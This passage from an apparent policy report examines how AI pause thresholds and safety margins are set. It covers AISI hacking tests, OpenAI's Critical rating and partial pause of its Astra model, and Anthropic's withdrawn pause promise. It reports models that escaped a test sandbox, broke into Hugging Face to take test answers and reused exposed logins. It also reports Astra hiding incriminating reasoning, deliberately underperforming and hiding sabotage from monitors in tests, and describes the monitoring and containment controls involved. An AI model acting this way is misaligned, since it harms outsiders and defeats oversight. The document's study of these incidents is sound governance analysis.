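A regulator who will accept only a small chance of a miss must still decide what level of ability to set as the danger threshold. The threshold should be below the danger point, the level at which real danger begins, and the gap between the two is the safety margin.

The margin has to allow for four things. Systems become more capable between one test and the next. They may go on improving after a bad result, while people confirm it and bring the work to a halt. The test may understate ability every time, usually because of weak elicitation. And any single result may come out low by chance. If ability grows steadily, the margin is a sum:

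margin = *g* × (*t* + *r*) + *b* + *z* × *s*

Here *g* is the growth in ability per month, *t* is the number of months between tests, *r* is the number of months it takes to respond, and *b* is the usual underestimate. The random error has standard deviation *s*, a measure of its typical size. The regulator chooses *z*, the number of standard deviations of protection.

### Error in the test

If the random errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the table gives the chance that a system exactly at the danger point scores below the line and so goes ahead.

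| Line's distance below the danger point | Missed, if the test is right on average | Missed, if the test reads one standard deviation low |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 84% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 50% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 16% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 2.3% |

A consistent underestimate of one standard deviation cancels one standard deviation of margin, so the chance of missing a system at the danger point rises from 2.3% back to 16%. The chance is lower for systems well past that point.

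In the earlier example with 1,000 systems, a test could miss at most 4.7% of the dangerous ones if a miss was 999 times as bad as a false alarm. A line about 1.7 standard deviations below the danger point keeps the miss rate that low even for borderline systems. Keeping the chance of missing any of ten dangerous systems to 5% required a miss rate of 0.5%, which puts the line about 2.6 standard deviations below the danger point. Lowering the line also causes more false alarms. With the line two standard deviations below the danger point, a safe system one standard deviation below it gets paused 84% of the time.

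Repeating a test reduces random error. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That success rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and forty attempts would halve it. But if all forty used the same poor prompts, the result would still underestimate the model's ability.

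Tests can greatly underestimate what a model can do. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Then a cheap harness, the software that wraps around a model and organises its work, closed the gap. These are the firm's own figures, but they suggest that a line drawn between Mythos and the other 17 would have been of little use. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

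In the comments on the 2023 post about conditional pauses, its author suggested having at least three auditors test each model and dividing the payment according to how much performance each one gets out of it. That would give auditors a reason to look for the harness before an attacker does. It would shrink *b* but wouldn't show how much of it was left.

The normal curve probably also makes very large errors look rarer than they are, because a newly discovered way of using a model can raise its ability by far more than the usual scatter between test runs. The 0.13% in the last row of the table is therefore not very reliable.

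### Growth between tests

AISI measures a model's progress in hacking by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the longest tasks the model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI put the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then beat the projections. If tests are six months apart, the time horizon can grow 1.7-fold between them at the older rate and 2.4-fold at the newer one. A safety margin based on the November estimate would have needed to be wider by February.

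Here is the whole sum for an invented case in which hacking becomes very dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours.

| Part of the margin | Assumption | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests | Six months, at one doubling per 4.7 months | 1.3 |
| Growth during the response | Two months at the same rate | 0.4 |
| Underestimation | Better elicitation would double the measured horizon | 1.0 |
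| Random error | Two standard deviations of half a doubling each | 1.0 |
| Total | | 3.7 |

A margin of 3.7 doublings is a factor of 13, which puts the line at about 7.7 hours. Testing every three months would raise it to 12 hours, and a return to the slower growth rate would raise it almost as much. If the test turned out to have no error, the 7.7-hour line would flag a model between 11 and 17 months before the danger point, depending on when the test fell. The 2023 post specified only "some room for error", which could therefore mean giving up a year or more of development.

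Developers' published testing intervals have been looser than this sum would suggest, and they have changed often.

| Policy | Interval | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every three months, with a buffer of six times the compute | No, replaced in October 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Aim: every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | That version no longer applies; Google has since published version 3.1 |
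| Anthropic, October 2024 | Every six months | No, rewritten in February 2026 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A published Risk Report every three to six months | Yes, with revisions up to May 2026 |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* set its safety margin equal to the interval between rounds of testing, which was a sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines a model's size, data, training compute and algorithmic improvements into a single measure. The company wanted early-warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within that margin of a critical capability. A model that had not yet passed such a test should therefore still be short of the critical level at the next round. But it might be only just short by then, leaving no time to respond, so the company has to rely on its promise to put work on hold at that point.

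Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests because three months had led to rushed elicitation, and its last round had still finished three days late. It accepted more growth in capabilities between tests in exchange for underestimating them less. Nobody can tell whether that is a good trade without figures for both, and Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". In one area, its tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, but it considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

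Anthropic's current interval applies to reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, each report covers every publicly deployed model, but an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

### How large one step can be

Hacking ability did not grow steadily in 2026, though steady growth is a convenient assumption. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the institute's hardest simulated network. The company's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, compromised it in every completed run, as did GPT-6.2 Astra.

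Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. Earlier AISI networks contained a deliberate weak path for models to find, but this one did not. The models were told to gain administrative control of the research systems and received no further help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months on the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

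Chance does not explain GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes in a row, because a model with a true success rate below 76% would manage that less than 5% of the time. The test conditions matter more, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many of them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

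All of this limits what we can infer from the test about attacks on real companies. It gives less reason to doubt the size of the step, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network. AISI also noted that better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guide could have improved the results.

But an all-or-nothing test exaggerates the improvement from one model to the next. The Last Ones has 32 stages. If a model had one try at each and the failures were independent, it would reach the end about 3% of the time with 90% reliability per stage, and about 72% of the time with 99%. Graded tests show a smaller difference between the same two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and that neither model solved any of the elite ones. That is still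 a very large gain for one new model.

OpenAI's own classification moved just as quickly. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyber capability, the level below Critical. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which was still in development. One definition of Critical is the ability to carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI later said its results supported the Critical rating.

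When models arrive in jumps, the margin in a pause rule has to cover the largest plausible difference between one tested model and the next, rather than the average growth over an interval, *g* × *t*. Tests during training help because they divide a jump into smaller ones.

The choice of test matters too. If a regulator had set the line at success in one out of ten runs on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it with no sign of trouble, and the next model would have been far above it. A line at the first completion of The Last Ones, the easier network, would have provided a real margin, triggering a pause in April, about four months before OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical. But it would also have stopped Claude Mythos Preview, which had beaten only a small, weakly defended network, and the regulator would have had to defend that decision without knowing what would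 happen in August.

### Breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 measures the margin in time. It borrows the idea of "breakout time" from the nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. The line would be set so that a skilled, well-resourced team that broke the rules would still need a set period to get from there to grave danger, which includes AI that can improve itself without human help and AI that enables biological attacks. A model could be harmless in itself and still be forbidden because it would bring a violator too close to that danger.

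The proposal calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years. The margin is meant to give institutions at least one year to detect a violation and act, since any estimate is expected to be rough. A three-year estimate can be too high by a factor of three and still leave that year, while the same error in a one-year estimate would leave only four months.

This puts the response time first, while the developers' policies mostly leave it out. It also explains why the line cannot stay fixed. A violator's speed depends on the available chips and methods as well as the best permitted model, so a regulator could allow a stronger model if chips were tightly limited, or a weaker one if more chips were available. If a much more efficient training method leaked, the regulator would lower the line and might order developers to delete their strongest models. Deletion would set violators back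 only as far as the best model whose weights were already public.

Breakout time is hard to measure for AI. Each pound of uranium takes about as much work to enrich as the last, but AI models speed up the building of their successors, so the last fifth of the way to danger may go much faster than the fifth before it. At the doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 34 in two years and about 200 in three, compared with 13 in the invented example. A secret team would probably have fewer chips than the leading companies and so progress more slowly, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

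The proposal's author also thought that, at current speed, AI capable of fully improving itself was only one to two years away. If so, a line that leaves two to three years of breakout time falls below models that already exist, unless tight limits on chips slow everyone down. The author was inclined to destroy the weights of several of the strongest models, including GPT-6. With this margin and forecast, a conditional pause becomes in practice an immediate one that also reverses some past progress.

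Developers can also pass the line at which others have paused without breaking any rule. In 2023, a commenter who raised this worry about rival laboratories and hobbyists imagined regulators banning any training run that used more than a fifth of the compute of a model that had failed its test. At the post's rate of algorithmic progress, developers who stayed under that limit could match the failed model in about 21 months. An unconditional pause erodes in the same way, as the post's author pointed out.

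Later evidence suggests that the time could be much shorter. In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier on narrow hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned that the finding did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC on attackers who are already tinkering, combining publicly available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models". They were exploiting old weaknesses, and the NCSC saw no new capability in their tools. But a pause that applied only to frontier companies would have a few months, at least on the narrow tasks, before models outside it reached the line. To allow for those models, the pause would need a lower line or rules that cover them too.

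### Harm before there is a verdict

Setting the line below the danger point protects against a wrong or late judgment about whether a model is dangerous, but not against harm during training or testing, which the first critic of the 2023 post feared.

Such harm occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both made less likely to refuse such work. The models had no direct internet access, but they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, where they took the answers to the test from a live database. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates to 11 July. As Willison recounts, the company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and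 OpenAI came forward five days later.

OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented. By its account, the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths to reach that narrow goal. They also used exposed login details for a few accounts on other services. OpenAI reported no sign that the models had tried to copy their own weights, which is what escape meant in the 2023 debate, and the harm was far below any legal or corporate definition of catastrophe. But containment clearly failed, and it did so before there was any verdict on the prototype.

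OpenAI never intended to release that prototype, so neither a rule requiring tests only before release nor a promise to report on public models would have applied to it. The other model was rated below Critical, the only level at which OpenAI's thresholds apply to models in development. The incident shows that systems can harm outsiders at a level of ability that the developer's rules classify as safe for continued development. It does not prove that the rating was wrong, because it is unclear how much each model contributed.

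The 2023 post called the chance of an escape during training or testing "negligible", but only for models that could not yet pass ten of the twelve ARC Evals tasks. The models of July 2026 very probably could, so the incident is stronger evidence for setting a low line than against the post's forecast.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. OpenAI described two such incidents at outside testers. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they would work as a real attacker does, while a setup mistake at Irregular had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet.

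These incidents show a conflict within the margin sum. Testers keep *b* small by removing refusals, supplying tools and making conditions realistic, but each of these steps makes the test itself more dangerous. If a developer tests more gently, it is safer in the short term but learns less about its model.

A second, lower line can ease the conflict. A developer that crossed it would have to strengthen containment and monitoring but could continue development. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a similar arrangement, in which "Tracked Capability Levels" call for assessment and protective measures before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI took a similar step in August, when it extended monitoring of Astra to training and evaluation and paused internal work that did not meet its new controls. A false alarm at the lower line would slow research somewhat, but much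 less than a halt would, so a regulator can set that line far below the danger point.

The developer needs containment that suits a model nobody has tested yet. It knows only how capable the last model was, so it has to assume that the new one may be better by the largest plausible step. If no available containment would hold a model that capable, the developer has to stop before training begins, based on a forecast of what the model could do.

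## What companies did when models reached their thresholds

By 2025, developers' safety frameworks commonly included a promise to halt development if a worrying capability appeared before the protections against it were ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists these commitments. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that a new model might have crossed its highest threshold for hacking, and it paused part of its work. Anthropic, the first company to publish such a framework, withdrew its promise to pause that same year, before any model had triggered a pause.

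### OpenAI's rule for a Critical model

Under the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the company must have strong safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger. It needs safeguards while it is still in development, even if the company never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

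- Find zero-day flaws, which are flaws that a program's makers do not know about, and build working attacks on them. It must manage this at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention.
- Devise new kinds of attack on well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI feared that one person with a model rated Critical in cybersecurity could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. The company must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The same requirement applies to Critical models in biology and AI self-improvement.

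OpenAI's instruction to halt "further development" could apply to the model in question or to every model of similar ability. Read literally, the instruction lets OpenAI end the halt by specifying a standard, though elsewhere the company requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI had no Critical standard in 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI more or less agreed, writing that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

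OpenAI did not do so in time. In May 2026 it published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. This document repeats the definition of a Critical cyber model under the name "Tier 3" but contains no instruction to halt. When announcing it, OpenAI called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. So when a model approached the threshold that August, the April 2025 version of the older framework was still in force, and only that voluntary document contained the promise to halt.

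### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI's first pause came before any finding about the new model. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited, more secure way to execute code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

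On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model, and it announced this the next day. It was applying the rule-out standard it had described in May, under which it had sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence that the model had crossed it. The company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

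Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to check how the models behaved. Many Astra workloads also remained paused, and the company was moving safety research into the new secure environments first.

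Under OpenAI's new controls, detectors inspected a model's internal activity at every step and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff could not clear a serious alert within 30 minutes, the company expected them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the controls added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored.

It is hard to say how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI later described the two-week pause as following the Hugging Face incident, and a developer that has just accidentally attacked another company has reasons to stop apart from its framework. Yet the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's posts also gave no dates that would show how much of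 the pause fell after 7 August. The clearest effects of the threshold itself are the pause on Astra work that lacked the new controls and the extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. Four days later, on 1 September, it publicly confirmed that Astra was Critical. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level.

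### The evidence for the rating and for release

OpenAI makes the case for the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and wrote much less text. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

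In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

These abilities are serious, but the definition requires zero-day attacks on "many" critical systems, and the post described such attacks on only a few. OpenAI took the cautious reading, though a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that the evidence was incomplete. AISI's test in December supported that cautious reading.

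OpenAI justified the release by citing better refusals, better alignment, monitoring and limited access. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate leaves out OpenAI's other defences, including separate classifiers and checks on accounts. At first, the company gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

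OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with bait to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, though a capable model might recognise a test based on a well-known incident.

The monitoring results were more troubling. Part of OpenAI's monitoring reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests that instructed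 the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But the results weaken one of the safeguards that justified the release and make future rule-out tests harder to trust.

### Whether OpenAI kept to its rule

The table compares the framework of April 2025 with what OpenAI did.

| Rule or expectation in the framework | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | OpenAI had not updated it when Astra reached the threshold |
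| Halt further development until there is a Critical standard | OpenAI paused the Astra work that lacked new controls, while other training and testing continued |
| Have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development | OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and monitoring, and judged for itself when work could resume |
| If a model can undermine its safeguards, make sure that the case for safety still holds | OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring, and relied mainly on its alignment |

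There is a good case that the rule worked. OpenAI acted on a suspicion that turned out to be right, accepted a delay and announced it publicly. A complete halt would have stopped the small training runs that the company was using to find out whether its models were safe. If the controls it introduced in August amount to a Critical standard, the halt could properly end for any work that met them. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protections, but the company did not cite that clause in its announcements.

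However, the response fell short of a plain reading of "halt further development", because some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI also never published a document that it called a Critical standard, which outsiders could have used to check its compliance. The company could argue that the halt did not yet apply in August because it had not yet confirmed the rating. That defence would be odd, because OpenAI had written in May that it treated being unable to rule out a threshold as crossing it.

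The second reading fits the words better, but the timing probably matters more than the departure from the text. OpenAI had 16 months to decide what protection a Critical model would need, but it worked out much of the answer only after it had one. Its staff were then setting the conditions for resuming work while every week of delay had a cost. There was also a dispute over who was doing the assessing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains.

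OpenAI has promised a new framework but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. In August it was rewriting the old one, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would put the burden of proof on the developer whether or not a model had crossed a threshold. The company described full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organises safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to release. By then the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI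 tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised much more explicitly to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models got ahead of its ability to protect them. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

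According to GovAI, the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. The second version, from October 2024, extended this exception to a far more ordinary situation. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. With several companies close together at the frontier, that condition might well be met just when keeping its promise began to put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

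In February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise. The third version of its policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that can help with chemical or biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation. Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. It also promised regular Risk Reports on the overall danger from its models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

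The same revision replaced Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research with one. A model crossed the old lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. A model crosses the new threshold if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, which is how Anthropic had measured the higher threshold. A model that could replace a junior researcher without doubling the pace of progress would have crossed the old lower threshold but not the new one. Anthropic had promised that, at the lower threshold, it would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It no longer promises this, although it recommends that developers in general make a "strong argument" for safety at the new threshold.

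The new threshold is also harder to test in advance. An evaluator can give a model a junior researcher's tasks and see how it does, but a change in the pace of progress takes months to appear. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has a similar problem. One of its two criteria is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, and OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator". If developers wait for such a sign before pausing, the acceleration the pause was meant to prevent will already have happened.

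### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic argued mainly that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, they would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It also could not count on persuading others to stop, because the zone of ambiguity weakened its evidence and it found that governments had shifted their focus towards competitiveness and growth.

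Anthropic might also have been unable to meet the requirements of its higher levels on its own. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered writing easier requirements for these levels but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It preferred to restructure the policy before any model reached them.

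A developer that faces heavy burdens when it declares a threshold crossed has an incentive not to declare it, which matters for deciding where to set the threshold. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as one justification for rewriting its rules, since the old ones could have produced a misleading picture of the risk. One Anthropic employee who worked on the rewrite described enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the company's protections were on track, but did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

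As a hypothetical example, suppose that each month of delay costs a developer $1 billion, and that it loses $10 billion in fines and lost business if outsiders discover it hid that a model had crossed the threshold. If declaring the crossing leads to a one-month pause, the developer does better to declare it whenever the chance of discovery is above 10%. If declaring it leads to a two-year halt, the delay costs $24 billion, so the developer does better to keep quiet even if discovery is certain.

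OpenAI's conduct over Astra fits this pattern. It quickly declared that the model had reached the threshold, but it faced a delay of only weeks and was about to let government testers examine the model. Anthropic, by contrast, was contemplating protections that might have taken years. A stricter response can therefore make a threshold less reliable, because the company that measures the model also bears the consequences of the result. Outside assessors would help, and so would a graduated response whose early steps are mild enough that companies have little reason to avoid them.

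Anthropic's solution was to let its staff write in a Risk Report that the danger is high without automatically stopping the company's work. That probably makes the reports more honest, but it also means that an honest report may change nothing. GovAI's reviewers expect that a report justifying a release despite unacceptable risk would provoke much less reaction than a pause.

Those reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, viewed the change rather negatively at first but became more favourable. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and stop, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Still, they expect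 the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without offering as much transparency. They also point out that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

### The charge of a broken promise

Critics mostly accepted that the old policy could not work, but objected that people had relied on it. One critic, the blogger thezvi, thought it better for Anthropic to admit the change in advance than to break the policy quietly later. But thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had still broken important promises, and had made it harder for AI companies to trust each other and for the public to trust them in the future.

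Much of the dispute is about what Anthropic had led people to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had once rebuked a sceptic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After the change, Hubinger maintained that he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

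The text partly supports Anthropic, because it contained an exception and the company had always kept the right to revise it. But a reader told that the conditions were clear would not have expected the company to remove them once they became burdensome, and GovAI's reviewers agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, defended the new version as an attempt to find commitments that would have more effect, given that the political environment was worse than the company had expected. Habryka replied that a commitment isn't firm if its maker is trying it out, so nobody can experiment with firm commitments in this way.

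Even Habryka, a strong critic, thought that pausing merely because of the old policy would have been a mistake, since it would have looked as though Anthropic had sabotaged itself and then wanted to hold others back. A promise that a company can rewrite is closer to a forecast of its own behaviour. A government can't count on such a promise to make the company stop, though it can still be useful, as it was in pushing Anthropic to build its ASL-3 protections.

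### Lines that move as models approach

Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds they wrote before seeing the models. But it can be hard to tell whether a company changed a threshold because it learned something or because the threshold had become inconvenient.

One response is a proposal for "retroactive" if-then commitments. Its author suggests imagining what a careful person would have written in 2020 and acting as if the industry had promised it. Such a person might have called for a pause once an AI system showed what looked like deception, or pretended to share its developers' aims. The author thinks models have now done, or nearly done, everything on such a list, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the companies have put them in place. The author puts little weight on whether the models technically met each condition,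 and thinks a system should only have to look potentially dangerous to justify a pause.

The proposal counters the bias that comes from getting used to each new ability. Something that would have alarmed people in 2020 seems ordinary once a widely used product can do it. Someone who imagines setting the rules back then also has no product launch to protect.

Nobody made these promises, so the author has to choose them with hindsight, which weakens the argument. Someone in 2020 might equally have proposed a pause when a machine could hold a convincing conversation or pass a bar exam, and few people now think either ability signaled imminent catastrophe. A critic of pauses could also invent a 2020 commitment whose threshold no model has reached. The condition for resuming is also very demanding, since the pause would never end if safety researchers never agreed.

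It is fairer to judge the industry by thresholds that people wrote down than by promises it is imagined to have made. One such threshold is the set of ten replication tasks in the 2023 post, which leading models have very probably crossed. Holding the industry to that threshold would still require judging whether it was a good one.

The direction of a change is also evidence of why a developer made it. If developers changed thresholds only because they had learned more, one would expect them to tighten thresholds about as often as they loosened them. Anthropic's revision did both. It added a category for models that could sabotage the training or use of later systems, but it dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and removed the lower threshold for AI research. A stricter procedure would apply any loosening only from the next generation of models onwards, so that no company could loosen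 a threshold for a model that was about to cross it.

### Faulty thresholds and faulty responses

Both companies had trouble with their rules, but better measurement would have solved only some of it. Some failures come from the threshold, which may misclassify a model or be unable to classify it at all. Others come from the response, when a company knows or suspects that a model has crossed the threshold but has no adequate plan or doesn't follow the one it has.

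The threshold worked fairly well for Astra. Its wording was loose, and the tests gave a warning only after the model had been built, but OpenAI reached what seems to be the right answer within days. However, OpenAI had not prepared a response in advance, and a more precise definition of Critical would not have provided one. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic had its protections ready, but its tests could not determine whether its models had reached the threshold.

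A perfect test would have addressed only some of the causes of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise. It would have made the danger easier to prove to governments and other companies, and might have led some of them to act. But it would not have made security against state attackers achievable or stopped a rival that was willing to take the risk. The employee who worked on the rewrite came to think it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". Such a line would have to come early enough to keep companies from imposing serious risk, yet late enough that the evidence would persuade the world to act. If no level of ability satisfies both conditions, a promise that depends on persuading others will fail wherever the company puts the line.

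The 2023 objection that nobody can reliably judge what is "very dangerous" therefore explains only part of what went wrong. Competition could have stopped companies from keeping the promise even if everyone had agreed about the danger.

OpenAI has since reached a similar conclusion about acting alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on the site ai-today.org, describes OpenAI's call for shared limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor the model. Shared rules would reduce the disadvantage of stopping first. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

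## Rules that do not wait for a finding of danger

OpenAI's proposal for shared limits leaves developers to agree on how capable a system may become before it needs a check. People who doubt that anyone can make that judgment usually favour another kind of rule, in which a government limits training compute, forbids progress beyond a certain point, slows progress down, or requires a company to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it. These rules can take effect before anyone has found a dangerous system, but they all require some other estimate.

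### Compute thresholds

A developer can calculate training compute before a run begins by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each one performs per second and by the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. An inspector who can count the chips can roughly check that figure.

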